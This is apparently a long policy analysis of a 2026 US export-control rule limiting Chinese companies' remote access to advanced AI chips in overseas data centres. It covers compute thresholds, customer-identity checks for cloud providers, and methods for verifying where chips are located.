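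BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the government's current term for AI.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This may matter most in practice, because the officials who must answer suppliers' questions about the rule did not choose its wording.

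### How the rule works without a new statute

BIS now requires a supplier to have a licence to deliver chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will give companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. Renting out computing time afterwards is still not an export.

Suppose a server maker sells 1,000 B200s to a Malaysian cloud company whose main customer will be in Hangzhou. The sale is an export or a re-export (a shipment from one foreign country to another), so BIS can allow or block it depending on how the buyer will use the chips, as it already does for chips that might help build weapons. The Hangzhou customer receives only a service, but BIS does not need to regulate that service.

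Many of these chips never pass through the United States, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan and other companies often build them into servers in Asia. US controls cover them through a foreign direct product rule, which applies to chips made abroad with US technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule still applies worldwide. Suppliers also cannot use the *de minimis* exception, which normally exempts a foreign-made product from US controls if only a small share of its value comes from controlled American parts.

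BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing control on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule materially narrows the older position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

The rule's method leaves a gap because deliveries within the United States are still not exports. A Chinese company could apparently rent a large cluster there, although BIS could regulate an identical cluster in Norway.

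### Knowledge, indirect access and linked data centres

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. In the INF Tech deal, Aivres found the tenant before Indosat bought the racks, so if it made the same sale today it would know about the Chinese customer and need a licence. A server maker selling to a neocloud that has no tenants yet would be less sure whether it needed one. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

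The rule covers "direct or indirect" access provided "to or for" a Chinese company. Indirect access would include access through a chain of resellers, as when a neocloud leases 1,000 B200s to a firm in Singapore that sublets them to a developer in Beijing. The word "for" seems to also cover a contractor outside China that trains a model for a Chinese client who never logs in. But the supplier must still know about the final customer, and the reseller has commercial reasons not to disclose the customer's name.

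A customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the customer is registered. Spring, the Singapore subsidiary through which ByteDance rents from Nscale, therefore counts. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act might not have covered it. The location of the data centre does not matter, although CyberScoop describes this part of the rule as covering data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. The rule might not cover a developer that actually moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and had no Chinese parent.

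BIS counts linked data centres as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they operate as a unified whole. Two halls in Johor that split the same jobs over a fibre connection would probably share one limit of 12 million TPP, while two halls with only an owner in common might each have their own. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. It also expects the threshold and how sites are added together to be key issues in public comments.

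Another possible dispute is whether a data centre's Chinese customers share one allowance or each have their own. BIS's summary refers in one place to supplying "companies" and in another to "an entity". The plural suggests a shared allowance, which is also the safer assumption for an operator.

An operator could try to avoid the rule by ordering chips for local customers and signing a Chinese tenant after delivery. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer within the country. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or another company, needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. This puts responsibility on the operator, which knows who its new tenant is, while Nvidia or Dell may have had no way to foresee the change.

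BIS will review licence applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on chip sales. Its H200 rule kept a presumption of denial for sending those chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. On paper, Nscale has a better chance of getting a licence to serve ByteDance in Norway than ByteDance would have of getting one to install its own H200s there. BIS's first decisions will show whether this is true in practice.

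### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The same division gives the limit for other chips.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 |

A GB200 rack holds 72 chips with a combined TPP of about 2.9 million. A data centre can therefore provide at most four such racks to Chinese customers without a licence.

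The limit may be lower still for the GB300, which can perform about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, far more than the GB200. BIS uses a chip's highest score in any number format, which for the GB300 would be 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, giving a limit of 200 chips.

To see what a tenant could train just within the limit, suppose it rents 760 H100s for 90 days and uses 16-bit numbers. Each chip can perform 989 trillion such operations per second. If the tenant achieves 40% of that:

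760 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The answer is the same for 333 B200s, because TPP rises in proportion to speed. Training with 8-bit numbers would double it.

Moonshot published enough figures about Kimi K2, released in July 2025, to estimate how long the cluster above would need to train it. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, which the cluster would need 115 days to perform. DeepSeek disclosed that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would take 760 chips 153 days.

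A cluster at the limit could not practically train Kimi K3, which was released a year after K2. If Moonshot did train K3 on 20,000 H200s, the smaller cluster would need 26 times as long, so a three-month run would take more than six years. The threshold therefore allows a Chinese developer to reproduce a leading Chinese model from 2025 at a single site, but not one from 2026. It also allows developers to adapt existing models and run a good deal of inference.

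TPP measures processing speed, so a tenant under the limit can use its chips for as long as it likes, although Wong refers to a "12-month aggregate processing cap". Under the same assumptions, a tenant could run 750 H100s for a full year without exceeding the limit and perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train three models like K2. Renting 1,000 H100s exceeds the limit, even for one week.

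A developer could also rent 700 H100s at each of ten unrelated data centres. It could use all 7,000 for inference, or to produce trial answers for reinforcement learning, without connecting the sites closely. Using them together for one large training run would be slower. It might also make the sites count as linked data centres, depending on how BIS treats connections that the tenant sets up itself. BIS says it wants to restrict the "training or running" of advanced models, but the limit is much better suited to restricting training.

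The best-documented large leases all far exceed the threshold. ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway total about 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold, and INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta is nearly eight times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s from the Japanese provider total 540 million TPP, which is 45 times the threshold if they are in one data centre or in linked ones. Most of the Chinese universities that bought small amounts of cloud time in 2023 and 2024 would be far below it.

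### The exemption for recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because BIS judged that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption is large because ByteDance and Alibaba both run such systems on a huge scale.

If all of ByteDance's chips in Norway were used to select videos for TikTok users, Nscale would need no licence to keep serving the company. Mixed use is harder to judge. If exempt work does not count towards the threshold, ByteDance could use about 14% of the chips for language models before the rest of the rule applied. If mixed use loses the exemption, even a small experiment could bring all the chips under the rest of the rule.

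Switching chips from exempt to restricted work would be a change of use and would require a licence, but the data-centre operator might not notice the switch. The operator would have to rely on the tenant's word or find a way to tell the two kinds of work apart.

### Clusters that were already running

Data centres that were providing more than the threshold to Chinese customers before the rule's publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The rule's wording is "obtain", so an application still pending on that day may not be enough. Certain shipments that were already on their way have a 30-day grace period.

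The 90-day deadline is hard to reconcile with the rest of the rule. A Malaysian operator might have bought its chips lawfully in 2025 and had the same Chinese tenant using them ever since. If the operator exports nothing after 19 November and transfers nothing to a new user, it is unclear which transaction would need the licence.

Perhaps for that reason, the stated consequence of missing the deadline is indirect, which is that the data centre would "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that expects to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so to one that plans to run its present cluster until it is obsolete, unless the restrictions also block spare parts and software.

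The legality of some deals made before the rule is also disputed. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Some suppliers could still face penalties if they broke the law at the time, rather than lawfully using a gap that BIS has now closed.

BIS already required a licence to supply advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Its best argument may be that Indosat's chips were "for" INF Tech, even though Indosat owned them, because Indosat bought the racks only after INF had signed. BIS could also cite its May 2025 statement, which defined a transfer to include a change of end user.

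Suppliers can point to BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, which put cloud computing outside the regulations. Wiley says that, before this rule, US controls did not bar data centres from providing such remote access. In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS also told "bona fide" data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips. But this assurance applied only "until further notice", and only to operators whose other activities were consistent with the regulations, which is the point in dispute.

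The suppliers seem to have the stronger case on ordinary commercial rentals. BIS would hardly have needed to create a new rule, with its own threshold and exemption, if it already had a clear one against large-scale remote access. BIS's argument is stronger for a cluster ordered specifically for one Chinese tenant than for spare capacity that a cloud company later rented out.

### The five countries, and the exception for American companies

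A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer will ever use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this second requirement as long as reports are filed. Stan says the American companies file them monthly, while Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. Microsoft therefore doesn't need a licence to bring chips to Johor for a data centre that runs its own software, but a Malaysian competitor does.

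The exemption does not cover the first requirement, which concerns data centres with Chinese customers. The two requirements overlap as follows, assuming that no other restriction applies and none of the work is exempt.

| Hypothetical delivery | Licence because of Chinese customers? | Licence because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Indosat buys a second large cluster for INF Tech in Jakarta | Yes | Yes |
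| Indosat buys chips only for Indonesian customers | No | Yes |
| Oracle adds 5,000 B200s in Johor for ByteDance | Yes | No, if the supplier meets the reporting conditions |
| Nscale adds 1,000 B200s in Norway for ByteDance | Yes | No |
| A Japanese provider with no other Chinese customers buys 300 B200s for Tencent | No | No |

The country requirement targets smuggling, where the tenant's identity may not matter. A company like the buyer in the Super Micro case might have no real tenants. Because every shipment needs a licence, BIS can ask whether the buyer has enough buildings and electricity for the chips it has ordered. The requirement burdens every buyer without an American parent, including universities and hospitals.

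BIS also restored the licence requirement for countries in its groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. This makes it harder to move the trade from Southeast Asia to the Gulf. Deliveries to Japan and most of Europe are still allowed if they do not serve large Chinese tenants.

Two other provisions affect Chinese developers less directly. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI processors, and one provision reduces the number of ways foundries and packaging companies can show otherwise when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chip made abroad through a design firm in, for example, Singapore.

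BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export-control category for model weights. A tenant that trains a model abroad can therefore still send the weights to China without being subject to that control.

### The rush to reserve capacity and the halt that followed

Chinese companies had some warning of the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process. The Business Times, citing three unnamed people, reported that Chinese companies were rushing to reserve Nvidia capacity, fearing that the scandal over Jensen Huang would provoke new restrictions.

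Reserving capacity at the last minute would have achieved little, because the 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already providing the capacity before the rule was published. A contract for chips that had not yet arrived does not remove the need for a licence. But a company that took over a running cluster in the second week of November gained three months, which is enough time for one training run.

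The disruption after 19 November seems to have gone beyond what the rule requires. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) says that Dell and Supermicro told buyers about the halt. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

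Both articles relay the same report, so they count as one piece of evidence. Nvidia declined to comment, but a pause would be a natural response to a new licence requirement while the company works out how to comply. American buyers in the four countries need no licence if the reporting conditions are met, so a halt that included them would go further than the law requires. The reports don't mention Brazil, the fifth country on BIS's list.

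Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary recorded $104 billion of revenue in 2025, according to TechSpot, but that figure overstates the sales at risk because it includes some revenue from Taiwan and China. If customers in other regions buy the undelivered servers, the halt will hurt buyers in Southeast Asia more than it hurts Nvidia.

Operators with Chinese customers complain mainly about the procedure. An executive at one cloud provider told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for the licence. The executive has an interest in a longer deadline, but the complaint is plausible. BIS wants companies to obtain an unfamiliar kind of licence within 90 days, and the comment period ends only a month before the deadline.

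Banks reacted as quickly as Nvidia did. According to Wong, Bloomberg reported on 25 November that global banks had frozen billions of dollars of loans for Asian data centres with ties to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. TechSpot gives the example of Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. Two people said that some of Aolani's bankers had stopped providing about $500 million of credit.

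At the price Indosat paid for INF Tech's racks, $500 million would buy about 11,500 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 29,000 H100s. That is 38 times the threshold, so Aolani could expect to need a licence unless most of the work was exempt. Its bankers would be lending against rent that the US government might stop it from collecting.

These reports support Wong's argument that the region's data centres are short of both loans and chips. They are weaker evidence that many data centres are already idle. A cluster that served Chinese customers before 19 November can keep running while its operator seeks a licence. The sites most likely to be empty are newly finished halls that have not received their servers. Wong also dates enforcement to 1 December, but the rule has applied to new deliveries since 19 November, and existing services have until February.

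Cluster owners will come under more strain if BIS refuses licences or does not decide in time. Under the financing assumptions used earlier, the owner of a cluster like INF Tech's would owe its lender about $68,000 a day whether or not it had a tenant. It could look for customers outside China, but other operators in the region would be doing the same, perhaps in a market that already had spare capacity.

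Wong writes that Southeast Asian governments spent billions of dollars on land, water and power grids to attract both American and Chinese companies. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further chip controls or a lower status in the US export system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could end up on the Entity List or face temporary export bans. A government that wants to protect its investment and keep its data centres supplied therefore has reason to help BIS check them, even if it opposes the rule.

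## Checking who the customer is

Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to find out who owns their customers. Banks have long done similar checks, called know-your-customer (KYC), to stop money laundering. They establish who a client is, who owns it and whether its transactions make sense.

### From a company's name to its parent

A KYC check on a tenant has roughly six steps. Most of the evidence in the table comes from a list of possible requirements adapted from banking in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023).

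| Step | Evidence | Who in a resale chain can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect identity and ownership | Registration papers, tax number, names of directors and owners, source of payment | The company that signs the tenant's contract |
| Trace the ultimate parent | Company registers, accounts, shareholder lists | The same company, or anyone to whom it gives the tenant's name |
| Screen against lists | The Entity List and US sanctions lists | Anyone who has the names |
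| Compare the order with the business | Stated purpose, products, staff, funding | The company that signs the contract, or a lender |
| Monitor use | Hours used, changes to the contract, IP addresses | The operator for the machines, the reseller for the account |
| Report and keep records | Copies of documents, reasons for decisions | Each seller, for its own customer |

The seller traces a tenant's parent by asking who owns the tenant, then who owns that owner, until it reaches a company with no parent. Suppose a holding company abroad owns 70% of a tenant in Singapore, and a developer in Hangzhou owns 80% of the holding company. The developer controls both companies, and its effective stake in the tenant is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%. The seller needs a document for each link, but some countries publish no shareholder lists, so it has to ask the tenant for proof and decide whether to refuse the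 order if none arrives.

A bank looks for a company's beneficial owner, meaning an individual who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. Egan and Heim use that definition. Export officials instead need to know where the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. INF Tech's founder is an American citizen, but the company counts as Chinese because its headquarters are in Shanghai. A large listed company may have no individual owner with 25%. A cloud company could therefore complete a bank-style check without learning where its customer's ultimate parent is based, which matters most for the cloud company's licence.

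Screening is quick but finds only names already on a list. In July 2026, US officials were still discussing whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List, so searching the list for the company would have found nothing.

Checking whether an order fits the customer's business takes more judgement. At April's price of $3.68 per GPU-hour, renting 400 B200s for a year costs about $12.9 million. If a new company with no product asks for that many, the seller should want to know where the money will come from. Egan and Heim list unclear funding as a possible reason to report a customer, along with large data flows to or from a country of concern and requests for far more computing power than today's leading models need.

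Even a careful ownership check shows only who owns a company on paper. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. That may be correct, but a shareholder list does not show whether an owner is acting for someone else.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Egan and Heim published their scheme in October 2023, when US cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access and preferred identifying customers who rented large amounts of computing power and restricting the risky cases.

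The checks Egan and Heim proposed would apply only to customers whose total use approached the amount of computation needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out the total without looking at a customer's data. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. On the assumptions used earlier, INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta would reach that in a little over two months. Kimi K2's training run would have stayed well below that amount. Egan and Heim expected to revise the threshold regularly, and more efficient training would be a reason to lower it.

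Two researchers recommended the scheme, and part of the idea soon became government policy. At the end of October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined those instructions with an order Trump had signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers. The proposal was therefore mainly about cyberattacks, and a Chinese company that gave its real name could generally have gone on renting.

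American infrastructure providers would have had to identify every foreign customer, however small, and the customer's beneficial owners. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to access the account, and keep these records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

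A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks would also have had to tell the department within 15 days. Its report would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the dates, the type of chip and the security of the model's weights. The department planned to set the technical threshold later, but Biden's order used a provisional figure of 10²⁶ operations. ByteDance's Norwegian cluster would need a little over a year to perform that many operations, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s would need about two months.

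#### What resellers would have passed on

Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign reseller of American cloud services would have had to run its own identity checks. The American provider would have sent the department an annual description of those checks and a list of its foreign resellers. If a reseller failed to fix a known problem, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

But the reseller would have kept the routine customer records itself. It would have given the provider a customer's name only when reporting a large training run it knew about, and the provider would then have forwarded that report to the department.

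The Chinese tenders of 2023 and 2024 show the effect. Yunda Technology, which sold Shenzhen University an Amazon account, would have had to verify the university's identity if Yunda was reselling under its own account. Amazon would have reported Yunda as a reseller but might not have learned the university's name, because the $28,000 the university spent buys far too little computing time to train a large model.

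The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the training reports and for the duties on foreign resellers. Trump's 2021 order still supported identity checks on direct customers, but the department has apparently never finalised those checks either.

### What the newer measures ask for

More recent US measures have mostly required customer checks for chips instead of cloud accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures that help foundries and packaging companies determine who they are making a chip for. These checks come too early to identify a cloud tenant, who may not sign a lease until a year or more later.

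Under either version of the Remote Access Security Act that IAPS compares, any requirement to identify customers would probably come from later BIS rules. Reporting under the Cloud Security Act would be voluntary.

| | 2023 scheme | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | About the computation used to train GPT-4 | None for identity checks; left for later for training reports | 12 million TPP provided to Chinese companies |
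| Who reports | The provider, on customers that match a high-risk profile | The provider, on large training runs by foreign customers | The supplier or data centre, by applying for a licence |
| Must resellers pass customer data upward? | The provider looks into subtenants where relevant | Only for large training runs | The supplier has to consider indirect access |

A limit on TPP is easier to apply when a customer signs up, because the provider knows how many chips it is about to rent out. A limit on total operations requires the provider to keep track of the customer's usage, but it also covers a customer who uses a modest cluster for years.

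### One cluster and four companies

Suppose a Malaysian investment company owns 1,000 B200s in Johor, which a local operator runs. A reseller in Singapore contracts for 400 of them and rents them to a tenant in Kuala Lumpur whose parent is in Hangzhou. Those 400 chips total 14.4 million TPP. Unless the tenant's work is exempt, the November rule applies because the parent is in China, but only the tenant is sure to know that.

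| Company | What it normally sees | Can it identify the parent? | Duty that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The operator's name and payments | No | Require the operator to report how much capacity goes to Chinese companies |
| Operator | The reseller's name, power use and network connections | No, though it may notice clues | Obtain the location of the parent's headquarters before giving access |
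| Reseller | The tenant's registration, bank and stated owner | Only if it traces the ownership | Trace and verify the ultimate parent, then pass on the result |
| Tenant | Its full ownership | Yes | Declare its parent, with a penalty for lying |

The reseller is in the best position to check the tenant, but it loses the rent if the tenant fails the check. The operator has a stronger reason to ask, because it may need the licence and wants to buy more chips later. It could refuse to switch on the 400 chips until the reseller shares the result of its check. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators to respond to the rule by reviewing both their contracts and their customer checks.

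To add up the Chinese total, an operator mainly needs to know where each tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters and how much TPP the tenant rents, so the reseller would not have to hand over its customer list. The reseller could instead give the names and documents to BIS or an independent auditor, who would confirm the reseller's answers so that the operator doesn't have to take them on trust.

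The 2024 proposal would not have helped here, because none of the four companies is American. If the operator had been American, the reseller would have had to identify the tenant, but the operator would have learned the tenant's name only if the reseller knew about a large training run.

Passing information up the chain also fails if a seller and its tenant both want to hide the tenant's parent company. The data centre used by the engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia knew that its customer was Chinese and suggested using a local company. It would have learned nothing new from another identity check. Inspections by someone else, or rewards for employees who report violations, would have had a better chance of exposing the arrangement. Congress increased such rewards for money-laundering cases in 2022.

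### How well banks find hidden owners

Banking offers better evidence on whether companies carry out checks than on how many hidden owners the checks reveal. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers became more evasive, breaking large transactions into smaller ones, which Congress later made a crime.

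*Global Shell Games* (2014) reports a field experiment on whether firms that set up companies for clients check who those clients are. Political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of these firms around the world. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed identification rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States.

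The experiment measured whether firms asked for documents, not how often a completed check would have found a concealed owner, and it did not test banks. It is still a warning for cloud companies that rely on a registration certificate, because the firm that set up the customer's company may never have established who was behind it.

Official registers of owners can help identify a customer, but their coverage changes. In January 2024, the US Treasury began requiring companies registered in the country to report their beneficial owners, partly because shell companies had made enforcement difficult. In March 2025, it exempted companies formed in the United States.

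Large computing leases should be easier to check than bank accounts because there are far fewer of them. A tenant that wants thousands of chips for five years has to satisfy the operator and often the operator's lender, and it will already have given its own bank documents showing who owns it. Small rentals compare less favorably with bank accounts, because a seller may deal with a customer entirely through a website.

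### Cost and privacy

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the 2024 proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the bureau did not know how many companies resell cloud services. It used 25 providers for the low estimate and, for the high one, 1,837 companies, including every American telecommunications reseller. Neither figure includes foreign resellers' own costs.

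The bureau assumed that checking a new account would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or about $39. That would wipe out the profit on a student who rents one H100 for ten hours at $3.50 an hour, but it would be trivial for the tenant in the earlier example, who rents 100 GPUs for about $3.1 million a year. Tracing a complicated ownership chain would take longer than 20 minutes. A lawyer who spent 40 hours on it at the bureau's rate of $157 an hour would cost $6,280, or 0.2% of that tenant's annual rent. This is a good argument for a size threshold, with thorough checks on large customers and light ones on everybody else.

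A broader system of checks can be expensive, as it is in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They expected their own scheme to cost much less because it would affect only a few customers of a few large providers. Their expectation was more plausible in 2023, before smaller cloud companies began leasing whole clusters to Chinese developers.

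Customers also worry about what a provider might learn from monitoring them, because their code, data and models are trade secrets. Some cloud companies sell services designed to keep even the provider from seeing this material. Egan and Heim reply that the provider already knows the number of chip-hours, the type of cluster and how the chips are connected, so it can run the proposed checks without reading the customer's code, data or models. They concede that the customer's stated purpose is hard to verify this way.

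If several providers compared their customer lists, they could spot one company renting from all of them, but US antitrust law may limit such exchanges between competitors. Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on what is allowed.

European privacy law could also make it harder for a data centre in Norway to send details of a customer's directors and owners to an American agency. The law protects information about people, so a parent company's name and headquarters should be easier to share than a director's home address or passport number.

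### American rules and foreign providers

The 2024 proposal covered American providers and, through their contracts, foreign companies that resold their services. Indosat, Nscale and the Japanese company that supplies Tencent would therefore have had no duty to check customers who rented chips those companies owned. The proposal excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries, so whether it covered ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor would have depended on which Oracle company provided the service.

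Some companies that commented on the idea in 2021 warned that tougher restrictions would drive foreign customers to non-American cloud companies. Others doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the Washington think tank ITIF, supported the proposal's aim but argued that the measures would be ineffective.

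A determined tenant may well get past a basic check, but a false declaration gives investigators a document to compare with other evidence. A seller that has promised to trace its customers' owners will also find it harder to claim that it never asked who they were. These benefits depend on somebody inspecting the records. The 2024 federal budget funded 350 staff at the Treasury's financial-crime agency, according to Egan and Heim.

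Foreign cloud companies could still move customers to places with weaker rules. Banking has the same problem, and governments have responded with common standards, a public list of countries with poor safeguards, and a network of 166 national agencies that share financial intelligence. Egan and Heim want similar cooperation on computing power. Until it exists, the US can influence companies like Indosat and Nscale mainly through their need for more Nvidia chips, which gives them a reason to check tenants even where their own governments do not require it.

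## Checking where chips are and what they are running

Identity checks depend on what a tenant and its sellers declare, but measurements can test some of those declarations. Timing a chip's replies shows roughly where it is, and its power use can show whether it is training a model. Neither reveals who the tenant is, so these measurements can only supplement identity checks.

### Where is the chip?

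The established method is to send an inspector to compare the serial numbers in the data centre with those in the export papers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, survey ten checks that could be running within about a year, and rate such visits as highly effective but costly. Inspectors can be deceived, however. The indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that the defendants set up non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection.

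Avellar and Grunewald also describe a spot check that needs no visit. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate nearby. A few requests would be enough to expose large-scale diversion:

chance of meeting every request = (share of chips still in place)^(number of requests)

If an owner had sent away 37% of its chips, the share of Megaspeed's imports that Nvidia's count did not account for, its chance of meeting ten requests for randomly chosen chips would be 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. An owner that had sent away 2% would meet all ten about 82% of the time, and BIS would need roughly 150 requests for a 95% chance of catching it. BIS would also need a register of who owns each chip, which it does not have.

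#### Timing a chip's replies

Location can also be checked automatically, by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because light in an optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond:

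maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which set out the idea in 2024, gives an example using real network measurements. A signal between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds each way. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, a chip that answers a landmark in Osaka that quickly is at most 933 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds each way, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres. Both Tokyo and Shanghai are within that distance, so the owner would have to prove the chip's location some other way.

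A slow reply is not evidence of smuggling, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. The method is much better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it has moved.

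Johor is a fairly easy place to check. A chip there should need only a few milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre, while one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26. Places close to China, such as Taiwan, need more landmarks. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests sending about 20 signals and using the fastest reply, because congestion can only add delay. It also suggests flagging a chip only after suspicious results over several hours or days.

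Customers can use the same arithmetic to check their providers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes how a customer could use public measurement servers to test whether a rented GPU is in the region the provider claims.

The method has three general weaknesses. A well-equipped owner may be able to manipulate the timing or compromise a landmark. Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and have another machine answer for it. A chip can also reply only when it is switched on and connected, so the method could not have verified the location of the boxed equipment that a BIS official found at a data centre Megaspeed was using.

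*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) addresses the second weakness by identifying chips from tiny manufacturing differences instead of keys. Tee and Happel had 24 H200s run a program whose results depend on how each chip's parts compete for access to a shared counter. One run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match from two runs was always correct. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is a problem when the location estimate depends on differences of milliseconds. A 1% variation in running time would create 29 milliseconds of uncertainty, equivalent to 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, or that nobody can imitate them.

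#### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets data-centre operators monitor the health of their GPUs. According to TechInformed, which relays a Reuters report, the software can also estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The company planned to offer this first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger security features than earlier ones. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still described the technology as under development. Operators can choose whether to install it, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that this may limit its usefulness against smugglers.

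The Chip Security Act would make some kind of check compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026. It would give the commerce secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad.

That mechanism could be something other than a timing check. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits, certification by an American company that it still controls the chips, signals to a landmark, and other methods the secretary approves. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds a similar choice of methods in the March 2026 text and objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the staged inspection alleged in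 the Super Micro case shows why unannounced audits matter.

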